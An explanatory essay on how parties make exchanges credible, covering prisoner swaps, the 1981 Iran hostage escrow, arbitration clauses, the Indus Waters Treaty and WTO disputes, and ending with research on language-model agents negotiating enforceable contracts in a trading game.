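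On the morning of 10 February 1962, American officials brought Rudolf Abel, a convicted Soviet spy, to the Glienicke Bridge between West Berlin and Potsdam in East Germany. Soviet officials came to the other end with Francis Gary Powers, an American pilot whose spy plane Soviet forces had shot down in 1960. James Donovan, the lawyer who negotiated for the United States, had also asked for Frederic Pryor, an American student in an East German jail. East Germany was to release Pryor at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing more than 20 kilometres away.

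On the bridge, people who knew Abel and Powers by sight identified them. Both delegations then waited. When the Americans heard that Pryor had crossed, the two prisoners walked to opposite ends of the bridge.

Until the two men set off, either delegation could take its prisoner home and lose only the deal. The Communist side took the larger risk, because once Pryor was free the Americans could have left with Abel without giving anything in return. They had little reason to do so, since Powers would have stayed in prison. During the walk, both sides were equally at risk, but only for the time it took to cross half the bridge.

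The exchange of 1 August 2024 was harder to arrange because seven countries held the prisoners. Russia and Belarus released 16 people, including the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. The United States, Germany, Poland, Slovenia and Norway released eight, and two children travelled to Russia with their parents. Russia chiefly wanted Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for a murder in Berlin, so the United States could not get its own citizens back unless Germany released him.

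The planes met at an airport in Ankara, where Turkish intelligence officers supervised the transfer of prisoners between them. Any of the main parties could have kept its prisoners at home before take-off, which would probably have ended the deal for everyone. Withdrawing was much harder after landing, because a plane could hardly leave without Turkey's permission. The neutral airport did not speed up the bargaining beforehand. Negotiators had hoped to include the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but he died in a Russian prison that February, before they reached a deal.

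### Exchanges in instalments

At talks in Istanbul on 16 May 2025, Russia and Ukraine agreed to exchange 1,000 prisoners each. Moving two thousand people takes days, so they did it in three daily groups, with each side releasing 390 people on 23 May, 307 on 24 May and 303 on 25 May. If either side had stopped after the first day, each would already have had 390 of its people back. By cheating, one side could have gained at most a single day's group, and it would have lost the rest of the exchange and probably later ones.

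Two sides that agree to exchange equal numbers of prisoners must still agree on which ones go home and when. In June 2025, Russia sent trucks carrying the bodies of Ukrainian soldiers to the exchange point and accused Ukraine of failing to turn up. Ukraine replied that the two sides had not agreed on a date. Exchanges resumed within days. They later stopped for about four months, until 5 February 2026, when each side released 157 prisoners after talks in Abu Dhabi. Both governments still had people to recover, which gave them a reason to keep their word even while they were fighting.

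Qatar, Egypt and the United States mediated a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas that began on 19 January 2025. Hamas was to return 33 hostages, some of them dead, over six weeks, and Israel was to release nearly 2,000 Palestinian prisoners. On the first day, Hamas released three women and Israel released 90 prisoners.

The exchange broke down twice near the end of the six weeks. On 20 February, Hamas handed over four bodies, including one it said was that of the hostage Shiri Bibas. Israeli forensic tests showed that it was not, and Hamas delivered her body the next day. On 22 February, Hamas released six living hostages, but Israel then withheld more than 600 prisoners in protest at the ceremonies Hamas had staged with hostages. Because Hamas had gone first that day, it could respond immediately only by stopping the next handover. Mediators restarted the exchange by pairing the delayed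 prisoners with four more bodies, which Hamas handed over without a ceremony.

The sequence broke down because the two sides had left the terms of the second phase for later talks. Hamas still held 59 hostages and wanted a permanent end to the war in return for releasing them. Israel wanted more releases without committing to one. The first phase expired on 1 March, and Israel resumed large-scale bombing on 18 March. Each side's last concession would have been to give up its remaining leverage. Sandholm and Lesser's analysis of instalments predicts this kind of trouble near the end of an exchange.

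Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Hamas freed all 20 living hostages on 13 October rather than over weeks, and Israel released nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees the same day. Returning the dead took longer, partly because the bodies had to be found. Israel did not recover the last one until January 2026.

### The Algiers Accords

Iran and the United States had a different problem in 1981, because they were exchanging hostages for money. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and the United States froze Iran's assets ten days later. Iran refused to negotiate directly. According to the White House Historical Association, its officials spoke Persian to Algerian intermediaries, who spoke French, so every proposal had to be translated twice.

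The two sides began January far apart. The Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a chronology compiled from press reports without checking them, reports that Hasan Ayat, a leading member of Iran's parliament, wanted the frozen assets back and the former Shah's wealth in escrow before any release. Iran valued the assets at $12 billion, including interest, and the Shah's wealth at $10 billion. Ayat said the Americans had offered $5 billion or $6 billion as a guarantee.

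Iranian officials threatened to put the hostages on trial. The White House said the talks had to finish by 16 January for an exchange to take place before President Carter left office on the 20th. But the deadline did not settle who should go first. Whichever side did would lose its leverage, because Iran's leverage was the hostages and the United States' was the money.

The solution appears in the Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), dated 19 January, and the documents attached to it. Algeria declared that the two governments had made "interdependent commitments". The exchange had four steps:

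1. The United States would move Iranian assets worth $7.955 billion into accounts at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent. They included 1,632,917.779 ounces of gold, valued at about $940 million.
2. Once Algeria's central bank reported that the assets had arrived, Iran would immediately let the 52 hostages leave.
3. The Algerian government would certify that all 52, whose names it had on an American list, had safely left Iran.
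4. Algeria's central bank would then tell the Bank of England to pay out the money.

Iran's central bank was to receive $2.87 billion, less than half of the money in escrow. The Bank of England was to send $3.667 billion back to New York to repay loans from bank syndicates with an American member. It would keep another $1.418 billion in escrow for other debts to American banks and for disputed sums. The escrow did not include the Shah's wealth, but the United States promised to freeze certain family property while Iran sued for it, and to help trace it.

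Time's *Hostage Breakthrough* reported that Iranian negotiators and American banks disagreed about the size of the loans and the interest on the frozen deposits. Setting aside the $1.418 billion kept this dispute from blocking the exchange. Under the accords, the two sides could keep arguing after the hostages were home, and either could go to arbitration if they still disagreed after 30 days.

### Who could still withdraw

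Either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice at any time before Algeria certified the departure. The effect depended on where the hostages were.

| Stage | If Iran withdrew | If the United States withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Money not yet in escrow | Iran kept the hostages and the United States kept the assets | The result was the same |
| Money in escrow, hostages in Iran | Iran kept the hostages, and the money went back to the United States | The United States got the money back after 72 hours, unless Algeria certified the hostages' departure first |
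| Hostages gone, departure not yet certified | Iran had no hostages left to withhold and would have lost the money | Iran still got the money if Algeria certified within 72 hours |
| Departure certified | Neither side could cancel the escrow | The United States could still hold back assets outside the escrow |

The notice period protected Iran when it was most vulnerable. Without it, the United States could have cancelled as soon as the hostages' plane left Iranian airspace and recovered the money before Algeria could certify their departure.

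Iran still depended on Algeria to certify truthfully. Algeria was well placed to do so, because its planes carried the hostages and its diplomats were at the airport. Lying would also have put its standing as a mediator at risk. *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*, from the Embassy of Algeria in Washington, still commemorates the mediation.

### The last five days

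American officials started moving assets before there was a final agreement. On Friday 16 January, they relabelled about 4,000 gold bars in Manhattan as the Bank of England's, according to Time. The Bank of England relabelled the same amount of its own gold in London as American, so nobody had to fly gold across the Atlantic. This step was reversible because the United States still controlled the gold in London. Carter's later order, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, "directed, and compelled" the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to transfer the Iranian assets it held.

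In the early hours of 19 January, Washington time, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed for the United States in Algiers. Carter then announced that the money would be released after the hostages, while Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, said the hostages would be released after the money. Both descriptions fit the accords, because Iran held the hostages until the money was in escrow, and the money stayed there until the hostages were free. Escrow let each government tell its public that the other had to act first.

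According to the Congressional Research Service account, two problems then held up the deposit. At about 10 a.m., reporters learned that the Bank of England was missing an approval from Iran's central bank. That afternoon, Nabavi objected to an 11-page appendix, which he said American bankers had written to make Iran drop its claims to anything above $8 billion. American bankers and some officials said the appendix was part of the original package. Algerian diplomats in Tehran reportedly persuaded the Iranians that the appendix did them no harm.

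Until the money was in escrow, either government could have withdrawn without losing anything already exchanged. But they would then have had to start again with Ronald Reagan, who had called the Iranians "barbarians". Iranian officials said they would not negotiate with him and would try the hostages as spies. That threat may have been a bluff, but the change of president gave both sides a reason to finish the deal.

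Algeria announced at 7 a.m. on 20 January that all the funds were in the correct accounts. At 8:06, Christopher told Carter that the planes had clearance to take off, according to Time's *Iran Hostages*. But they didn't leave until about 12:25, shortly after Reagan took the oath of office. Time attributed the delay to an apparent wish to insult Carter.

The accords required Iran to act "immediately", but set no specific time and no penalty for delay. The money kept earning interest in escrow, so waiting didn't cost Iran any. The United States could give notice, but it would then have had to wait three days and put the hostages at risk. Iran therefore had an advantage like that of the stockbroker in Chadha and colleagues' example, and used it to choose when to act, although escrow protected the money itself.

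### Money outside the escrow

The escrow did not cover everything the United States had promised. Iranian deposits in the domestic branches of American banks were still subject to court orders, because some 380 companies had sued Iran for about $3 billion. The accords gave the United States months to move those deposits. Iran released the hostages before it received the money, so it had to trust the next American government.

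That trust briefly looked doubtful. The day after the release, the Reagan administration said it was reviewing the agreements, and there were rumours in Washington that it might abandon them because of how Iran had treated the hostages. A White House spokesman said international law and custom bound the United States. The transfer of $2.038 billion followed on 17 August 1981, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000).

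Refusing to make that transfer would have hurt American companies with claims against Iran, as well as Iran itself. The first $1 billion went into a security account at a Dutch bank, to pay the companies if they won their claims. The rest went to Iran.

A separate dispute arose over the money left in one account from the $3.667 billion after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had repaid the bank loans. Refunds and interest had raised this surplus to about $485 million by March 1986. The United States argued that the accords did not say what should happen to it and that the two governments should negotiate. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986) rejected the idea that the United States could keep Iranian money that was not needed for the agreed purposes. In 1987, the tribunal ordered an immediate transfer to Iran. A rule in the accords for leftover money would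 have avoided years of litigation.

### The security account

The tribunal that decides these claims sits in The Hague. Iran and the United States each appoint three of its nine members, and those six choose the other three. Its awards against Iran are paid from the security account, so a company that wins doesn't have to find Iranian property to seize. Whenever the balance falls below $500 million, Iran must promptly restore it to that level, until the tribunal's president certifies that Iran has satisfied every award against it.

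Schwebel and Teitelbaum (2017), in *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal*, count more than 3,900 completed cases. Time's *Why the U.S. Owed Iran That $400 Million* puts the resolved private American claims at $2.1 billion, more than twice the first deposit. The account therefore needed refilling. Iran refilled it for years, and the tribunal allowed Iran to use the interest the account had earned.

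On 5 November 1992, several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million. Iran did not restore it to $500 million. When the United States complained to the tribunal, Iran replied that only two private claims were left, worth at most $62 million before interest, so the account already held enough. The United States argued that the minimum was fixed so that nobody would have to guess the value of undecided claims. The United States also had a large counterclaim pending.

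The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal ruled in December 2000 that Iran had been breaking its obligation for eight years. The tribunal expected Iran to comply and so did not order it to pay, but Iran paid nothing. *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) formally requested compliance and acknowledged that the tribunal had no power to enforce its decisions. The United States had asked the tribunal to stop hearing Iran's remaining claims until Iran paid. The tribunal refused because its mandate was to decide claims, and this refusal left Iran with little to lose by not paying.

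Iran maintained that it had met the account's purpose by paying every award, and it pledged to add money if an award ever required it. The security account seems to have served private claimants well, even though Iran broke the rule about its size. Iran could not take back money already in the account, but its duty to add more was an ordinary promise, which weakened once the hostages were home and few private claims remained.

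The tribunal still has not finished its work. In 2016, Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* estimated that it might need another 70 years if it took its remaining cases one at a time. Mondaq reported in February 2026 that the tribunal was still deliberating on the largest of Iran's claims, which it had heard in 2019. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, Iran has reportedly also filed a new case over American military operations since early 2025.

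### Features that recur

These exchanges are famous cases, not a random sample. Negotiations that fail early often leave no public record, since neither government gains by publishing them. Unsuccessful attempts may also have had neutral airports and respected mediators, so we can't tell from these cases how much any feature raises the chance of success. They are better evidence of how each feature works and where it fails.

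Releasing people at the same moment protects both sides only if each can see what the other is doing. On Glienicke Bridge, both sides could easily see the exchange of two men, but the Americans needed a message from Checkpoint Charlie to know that the third had been released. A neutral place also helps by making it harder for either side to seize everyone or leave with its own prisoners. In the Iranian case, the hostages and the money could be released hours apart because the Bank of England already held the money.

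Someone must also check the identity of the people handed over. A companion can recognise a living prisoner in seconds, but Israeli laboratories needed hours to identify a body, and Hamas had completed that handover by then. Algeria had a list of 52 names, and six Algerian doctors examined the hostages before they left. Iran reportedly wanted the medical reports partly to answer any later accusation of mistreatment.

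Small instalments worked best between Russia and Ukraine, which exchanged equal numbers of prisoners and expected to do it again. They worked less well in Gaza, where the final instalment was tied to the end of the war. Guarantors helped in both places by arranging new terms when a handover stalled. Algeria, Turkey and Qatar gained diplomatic standing from successful exchanges, which gave them some reason to be fair to both sides, but none of them could force a government to continue.

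The prospect of future exchanges encourages governments to keep their promises, but it can also encourage them to take more prisoners. The Washington Institute raised this concern about a deal to give Iran access to about $6 billion held in South Korea, noting that the United States had already paired transfers of Iranian funds with releases in 1981, 1991 and 2016. The money went to restricted accounts in Qatar in September 2023, and Iran and the United States each released five prisoners. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said that Iran would not be able to use the money for the time being. The United States still had influence over the money after the prisoners were home, whereas in 1981 the Algerian certificate had put the funds beyond its influence.

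## The legal record of arbitration clauses agreed before a dispute

An arbitration clause lets the parties to a contract or treaty agree on a procedure at the start, whereas governments that exchange prisoners usually have to work one out in the middle of a quarrel. The clause helps only if neither party can escape it once a dispute begins, so lawmakers and courts have gradually removed the ways of escaping it.

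### Why the timing of the agreement matters

Suppose Ann's company in Hamburg sells machines to Bob's company in São Paulo, and they might later disagree over a sum of 100. Whichever company sues first, in its own country's courts, can expect to get 70, and the lawsuit would cost each side 15. Arbitration in a neutral country would give each side 50 on average and cost each 10.

When they sign the contract, neither knows who would sue first. A court case is therefore worth 35 to each of them on average and arbitration is worth 40, so both prefer an arbitration clause. But if they sign without one and Ann later sues in Hamburg, she expects 55 from the lawsuit and only 40 from arbitration, so she has no reason to agree to arbitrate.

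Bob could offer to pay Ann to accept arbitration. Arbitration would raise his prospects from 15 to 40, so any payment between 15 and 25 would leave both better off. But they would have to agree on the payment when they can't agree about the 100. Ann may also see his offer as a sign of weakness, and a party that owes money often gains from delay. Opponents sometimes agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, usually when something else they want depends on it. For example, Iran and the United States created their claims tribunal as part of the hostage settlement.

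This reasoning depends on Ann and Bob not knowing which side of a dispute they will be on, but a company that writes the terms for millions of customers knows which side it will be on.

### Closing the ways out

Suppose Ann and Bob did include an arbitration clause, and Ann now wants to avoid it. She might claim that the whole contract, including the clause, is void because Bob tricked her into signing it. Courts treat the clause as a separate agreement, a doctrine called separability, so it is not void merely because the rest of the contract is.

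The United States Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin* (1967). A paint company said that a consulting firm had lied about being solvent, and the court left that accusation to the arbitrators because it did not concern the arbitration clause itself. In *Fiona Trust v. Privalov* (2007), Britain's highest court also left to arbitrators the shipowners' claim that their contracts had been obtained through bribery. A party can still avoid arbitration by showing that it never agreed to arbitrate, for example because somebody forged its signature.

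Ann might instead argue that the clause doesn't cover this dispute. If the arbitrators had to wait for a court to decide, she could stall them by raising the objection. The Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, a 1985 United Nations template that many countries have adopted, lets arbitrators rule on their own jurisdiction. If they rule early, the losing side has 30 days to ask a court to review the decision, and the arbitrators may continue the case in the meantime. American courts decide jurisdiction themselves unless the contract clearly leaves it to the arbitrators.

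She might also refuse to appoint an arbitrator, which has worked in the past. The peace treaties of 1947 sent disputes with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania to commissions of three. Each side was to name one member, and the United Nations Secretary-General would name the third if the two sides could not agree. When Western governments accused the three countries of violating human rights, all three refused to name their members. In 1950, the International Court of Justice advised that this broke the treaties, but that the Secretary-General could not appoint a third member while one side's seat was empty, so the refusal blocked the procedure. Modern clauses and laws prevent this by naming an outside authority to fill any empty seat. Under the Model Law, a party generally has 30 days to appoint an arbitrator before the authority does.

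Ann's last option is to ignore the proceedings and the award. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Article II requires their courts to send the parties to arbitration if one of them asks and they have a valid written agreement, so Ann's lawsuit in Hamburg should fail. Article III requires the courts to enforce awards made in other countries, so Bob can take his award to a court wherever Ann has property.

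Article V lists the only grounds on which that court may refuse. They include an invalid arbitration agreement, a lack of proper notice, arbitrators who exceeded their powers, and a conflict with the country's public policy. A judge may not refuse simply because the arbitrators misread the contract.

Most awards are confidential, so evidence about compliance comes largely from surveys. In 2008, Queen Mary University of London and the accounting firm PwC surveyed companies' in-house lawyers. Of those who took part, 84 per cent reported that losers complied voluntarily in more than 76 per cent of their arbitrations. These lawyers were describing their own cases, and their companies may have had unusually reliable opponents.

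Collecting from a government is harder because the law protects much of its property abroad. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos won about $50 billion from Russia in 2014 and were still trying to collect it more than ten years later.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

When Britain divided its Indian empire in 1947, the new border separated farmland in Pakistan from canal works in India. The Hindustan Times' *Pact born out of Partition* recounts that India stopped water flowing into some of the canals on 1 April 1948. A 1960 treaty that the World Bank helped negotiate gave Pakistan most of the use of three western rivers and India three eastern ones. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers if the plants' designs stay within certain limits.

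The treaty offers two ways to resolve a dispute. A neutral expert, who is an engineer, can decide certain technical questions, and a court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can decide any question about the treaty. On 19 August 2016, Pakistan asked for a court to examine two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India wanted an expert instead, but didn't request one until 4 October.

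Those six weeks were decisive because the treaty bars either side from starting a court case on questions that an expert is already handling. The court held that India's later request could not stop a case that had already begun, according to *The Court of Arbitration Renders its Award on Competence* (2023) from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which provides the tribunal's secretariat. A clause that offers a choice of procedures can therefore create a race to file first.

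An outside authority can overcome one party's refusal to appoint arbitrators only if it is willing to act. India refused to name either of its two arbitrators or to help choose the three neutral members. The treaty had a procedure for this, which the Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* describes. A World Bank official drew lots to decide who would appoint the neutral members, and the draw selected the World Bank's president, the head of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States. But in December 2016 the World Bank paused the appointments and did not resume them until March 2022. India opened the Kishenganga plant during the pause.

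India argued that the treaty required the two sides to go to a neutral expert first, and to a court only if the expert found the matter outside his role. The new court's five appointed members unanimously rejected this in July 2023. An earlier court, to which India had appointed arbitrators and presented its case, had rejected a similar argument about Kishenganga. India's former commissioner for the Indus, P. K. Saxena, argued in *Indus Waters Treaty 1960* (2023) that the new court's existence violated the treaty.

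### India puts the treaty in abeyance

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up support for cross-border terrorism. It also cited population growth, its need for clean energy and Pakistan's refusal to renegotiate the treaty.

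The Court of Arbitration held in its *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (June 2025) that India's decision to hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance did not end the court's authority, because its jurisdiction depended on the facts when Pakistan filed its case in 2016. The treaty also remains in force until both governments ratify another treaty to end it, and it gives neither government a right to suspend it alone.

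India had lost a similar argument against Pakistan at the International Court of Justice in 1972. The judges reasoned that a disputes clause may exist partly to test whether a suspension is valid, so a state can't disable the clause just by declaring the treaty suspended. This protects a treaty's disputes clause much as separability protects an arbitration clause in a contract. The tribunal also cited a border arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia, which the arbitrators continued after Croatia tried to end it partway through.

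The June 2025 award left open whether India's decision was lawful. On 31 August 2026, the tribunal ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force and that none of India's reasons justified suspending it, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters Treaty Remains Suspended* (2026).

The tribunal also restricted construction at Ratle. The Tribune's *‘Illegal body’: India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters Treaty ruling* reports that India may not pour concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above specified heights until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. The expert, whom the World Bank appointed in 2022 at India's request, should decide around July 2027. A finished dam is a commitment in Schelling's sense, because removing it would be so expensive that Pakistan would probably have to accept it. The order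 is meant to keep India from settling the dispute by building the dam before the expert decides. The tribunal refused some other restrictions that Pakistan wanted.

India rejected the award the same day, saying that the tribunal was illegally constituted and that its rulings would not affect work on the western rivers. On 20 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said there was "absolutely no change" in India's position, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘No change on Indus Waters Treaty stance’*. Two days later, Pakistan's climate change minister said in New Delhi that he would discuss the treaty if India formally invited him to, according to *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước nước sông Ấn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Nhân Dân.

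The legal safeguards worked, since India could not stop the tribunal from forming, continuing or ruling. But the New York Convention offers Pakistan little help, because there is no debt that a foreign court could collect by seizing Indian property. Geography has probably restrained India more than the award has. *India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) reports that holding the treaty in abeyance has given India more room to work on the western rivers, but that any large-scale storage or diversion is still years away.

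### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

Countries that join the World Trade Organization (WTO) accept its dispute procedure before they know whether they will be accusing or defending. A panel hears each case, and its report becomes binding almost automatically unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal.

But every WTO member has to consent to each appointment to the Appellate Body. The United States complained that the body was exceeding its powers and missing its deadlines, and began blocking appointments. By December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal. In May 2025, the United States blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies, the 87th time it had done so, according to Kanth (2025), in *WTO*.

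A country that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to a body with no members, which stops the panel's report from becoming binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. The Indus treaty gave outsiders the power to fill the seats that India left empty, but nobody has that power at the WTO.

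In March 2020, 16 members agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains that the arrangement relies on Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets members settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators, under rules modelled on the Appellate Body's.

The WTO's interim appeal arrangement is a conditional commitment, because it binds each participant only towards the others. If Canada, a participant, has a dispute with a country outside the arrangement, it can still block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Joining therefore doesn't require a country to give up this option against opponents who have kept it.

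Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* reports that Barbados became the 60th WTO member to join the MPIA. That count appears to include each European Union country separately. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States or India.

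Arbitrators issued their first award under the arrangement in 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the European Union over frozen fries. In 2025 they decided an appeal between the European Union and China about patent lawsuits. There have been few such cases, and the countries that joined may already have been more willing than others to obey rulings. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that all WTO members will eventually join the arrangement.

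The arrangement shows that countries can repair a disputes procedure after it has failed, as long as they are thinking mainly of future cases. They could agree because most of them did not yet know who would win or lose under the new procedure. The United States, which objected to how the Appellate Body worked, had no such reason to accept a close copy of it.

### Thousands of claims at once

In 2011, the United States Supreme Court ruled in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* that companies could use arbitration clauses to prevent class actions, lawsuits in which one person sues on behalf of many. Hardly anyone arbitrates alone over a $30 overcharge, so a company with such a clause had little to fear from small claims. To make the clauses look fair and keep judges from striking them down, many companies promised to pay most of the arbitration fees.

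Lawyers then began signing up thousands of clients online and filing an individual claim for each. In one dispute, about 31,000 customers accused Uber of discrimination because it had waived delivery fees for orders from Black-owned restaurants. The American Arbitration Association, a private arbitration provider, expected to charge Uber about $92 million, or nearly $3,000 per case. Uber asked the New York courts to block the charges. In 2022 an appeals court refused, noting that Uber had chosen to ban group claims.

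The food-delivery company DoorDash refused to pay the arbitration fees for more than 5,000 claims from its couriers and wanted a class settlement instead. In February 2020, a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate the claims one by one, as its own contract required. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after users of its Echo speakers filed about 75,000 claims.

Mass filing gives customers leverage because the company must pay fees on each claim, and these are the same for weak claims as for strong ones. If a claim is worth $200 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, the company expects to lose $20 in the award and $3,000 in fees, so it would rather settle for several times what the claimant could win than arbitrate. Cheap filing has also encouraged large numbers of disputes over American medical bills, though the loser pays the arbitrator in those cases.

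Companies and arbitration providers have since changed their rules. In 2024, the American Arbitration Association introduced a flat initial fee for mass filings and a special arbitrator to deal with procedural objections before the larger fees fall due. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, switched to a provider whose rules let the results of a few test cases govern many others. A federal appeals court refused to enforce Live Nation's new arbitration clause in 2024, partly because the other claimants would have had no say in the test cases. But another appeals court that year refused to make Samsung arbitrate with about 35,000 people, because they had not proved that they had agreed to arbitrate with it.

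### When one side writes the clause

Critics argue that consumer arbitration lacks what makes a clause fair between Ann and Bob. The company drafts the terms, knows it will usually be the defendant, and can choose an arbitration provider that depends on it for business. The customer often can't buy the product without clicking "accept". In 2009, the National Arbitration Forum, which handled many credit-card debt cases, stopped taking consumer cases after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding its ties to debt collectors.

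A 2015 study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American government agency, examined claims about financial products that consumers and companies filed in 2010 and 2011. Arbitrators had ruled on consumers' claims in 158 cases and granted some relief in 32. Many cases settled on terms the agency could not see, and these may have included the stronger claims. The small number of claims is therefore better evidence for the critics than the rate of relief, because it suggests that most customers with minor losses never filed.

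Defenders reply that courts are not much use to most of these customers either, since few lawyers will take a small case. They also argue that arbitration lowers companies' costs and, with enough competition, their prices. Judges can refuse to enforce terms that are too one-sided, as they did with Live Nation's. These points support arbitration as a cheap way to resolve individual claims, but they don't justify also letting companies ban group claims.

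Some critics would allow consumer arbitration only if both sides agree to it after the dispute arises. Defenders answer that this requirement would nearly abolish consumer arbitration, because by then one side will usually prefer to go to court or delay. They are right if both sides must consent, but the law can instead leave the choice to the weaker party. Under a 2022 American law, a person who alleges sexual harassment or assault can choose to go to court despite signing an arbitration clause, while the employer remains bound by it. A similar rule for consumers would keep companies from backing out of arbitration while letting customers choose a class action. Companies would then lose the protection from class actions that critics see as the main purpose of these clauses.

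## Tests and first uses with AI agents: contracts, mediators and escrow

A company that signs an arbitration clause has property that a court can seize, and usually a reputation to protect. An AI agent may have neither, because its operator can start it for one deal and shut it down afterwards. Researchers have therefore begun testing which arrangements make such agents keep their promises, using large language models that can negotiate in ordinary language on a user's behalf. Some companies have also built or proposed escrow systems that let agents pay each other.

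### Contracts in a trading game

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested binding contracts in a board game called CT-Bench. Two agents, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that fails scores nothing. Each agent is instructed to care only about its own score.

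In the main version of the game, the agents can't swap chips directly. They can only promise to pay for each other's later steps, and either can break that promise. Once an agent has crossed the squares it needed help with, it no longer depends on its partner, so whoever helps first may be cheated.

The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them both agents could reach the goal alone, on another 20 neither could, and on the remaining 40 only Red could. Before the first move, the agents had eight turns to agree on one of three kinds of contract:

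- A coded tile contract lists the squares that each agent will pay for. A program makes the payments automatically, and an agent that can't pay scores zero.
- A tile contract in ordinary language covers the same kind of promise, but nobody turns it into code. Another language model, acting as judge, rereads the negotiation at every move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
- A points contract gives one agent some of the other's 20 points if the other reaches the goal.

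The table gives averages over six models from 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of Llama 4 and two of Qwen 3.

| | Share of the highest possible joint score | Both agents reached the goal | Agents agreed on a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | – |
| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 92% |
| Coded tile contract | 89% | 79% | 80% |
| Tile contract in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 87% |

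Only the coded tile contract clearly helped. A points contract gives an agent a reason to help its partner finish, but doesn't bind it to spend a tile on any particular square.

Coded contracts also helped less when cheating was harder. In another version of the game, where the agents could swap chips on the spot, the coded contract raised the share of games in which both agents finished from 65 per cent to only 71 per cent. Much of its value in the main version therefore seems to come from protecting the agent that performs first.

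Three models account for nearly all of the gain. When GPT-4.1 played itself, the share of boards on which both agents finished rose from 43 per cent without a contract to 76 per cent with coded contracts. When the Qwen models played themselves, the share rose from 44 to 80 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 68 per cent for the smaller one. The other three models already did well without a contract, and their results changed by at most 4 percentage points.

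Contracts in ordinary language did the most harm on boards where each agent needed the other. Both agents finished 46 per cent of the time with these contracts, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves that the judge approved, so the judge's mistakes don't explain the result. Both kinds of tile contract covered only about 1.3 of the 2 squares each agent needed, so the agents had to make further deals during the game. They proposed half as many with an ordinary-language contract as with a coded one, often saying that they already had a contract. They seem to have treated a vague agreement as complete.

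### Who gained from the contracts

On the boards where only Red could finish alone, Blue scored 68 per cent more with coded contracts than without them, while Red's score did not change significantly. Red could have charged for its help, but about half of these contracts had each agent pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models could not work out which squares to ask for. The agents were much less even-handed when bargaining over points, which is simpler. In 39 per cent of those contracts on these boards, only one side received anything.

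Red opened every negotiation. In points contracts it secured about 60 per cent of the points under negotiation, even on boards where neither agent had the stronger position. This looks like an advantage from going first, but Blue never opened, so the experiment can't rule out some other effect of being Red. The opening offer was not binding, so any advantage from going first came from persuasion, not from commitment.

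Some agents tried to sound committed anyway. One Qwen agent in the stronger position told its partner, "I strictly benefit or I walk". When Red made take-it-or-leave-it offers like this on boards where it was stronger, the resulting points contracts promised it an average of 7.4 points more than it gave up. Nothing prevented Red from backing down, so Blue could have refused to test whether Red would actually walk away.

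Knowing more about the other side helped the stronger agent. Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 agents with each one's position, chips and best route either visible to the other or hidden. In points contracts, Red's net gain was 12.9 points when it could see how much Blue needed help and 5.1 when it couldn't. An agent whose reasoning others can inspect might therefore get worse terms, even if inspection also makes its promises more believable.

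Every model played each board once under each kind of contract, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times. With so few runs, the averages across boards are informative, but the results for any one board are not. Every model played against a copy of itself, so the experiment does not show how two different models would bargain.

### Mediators and contracts compared

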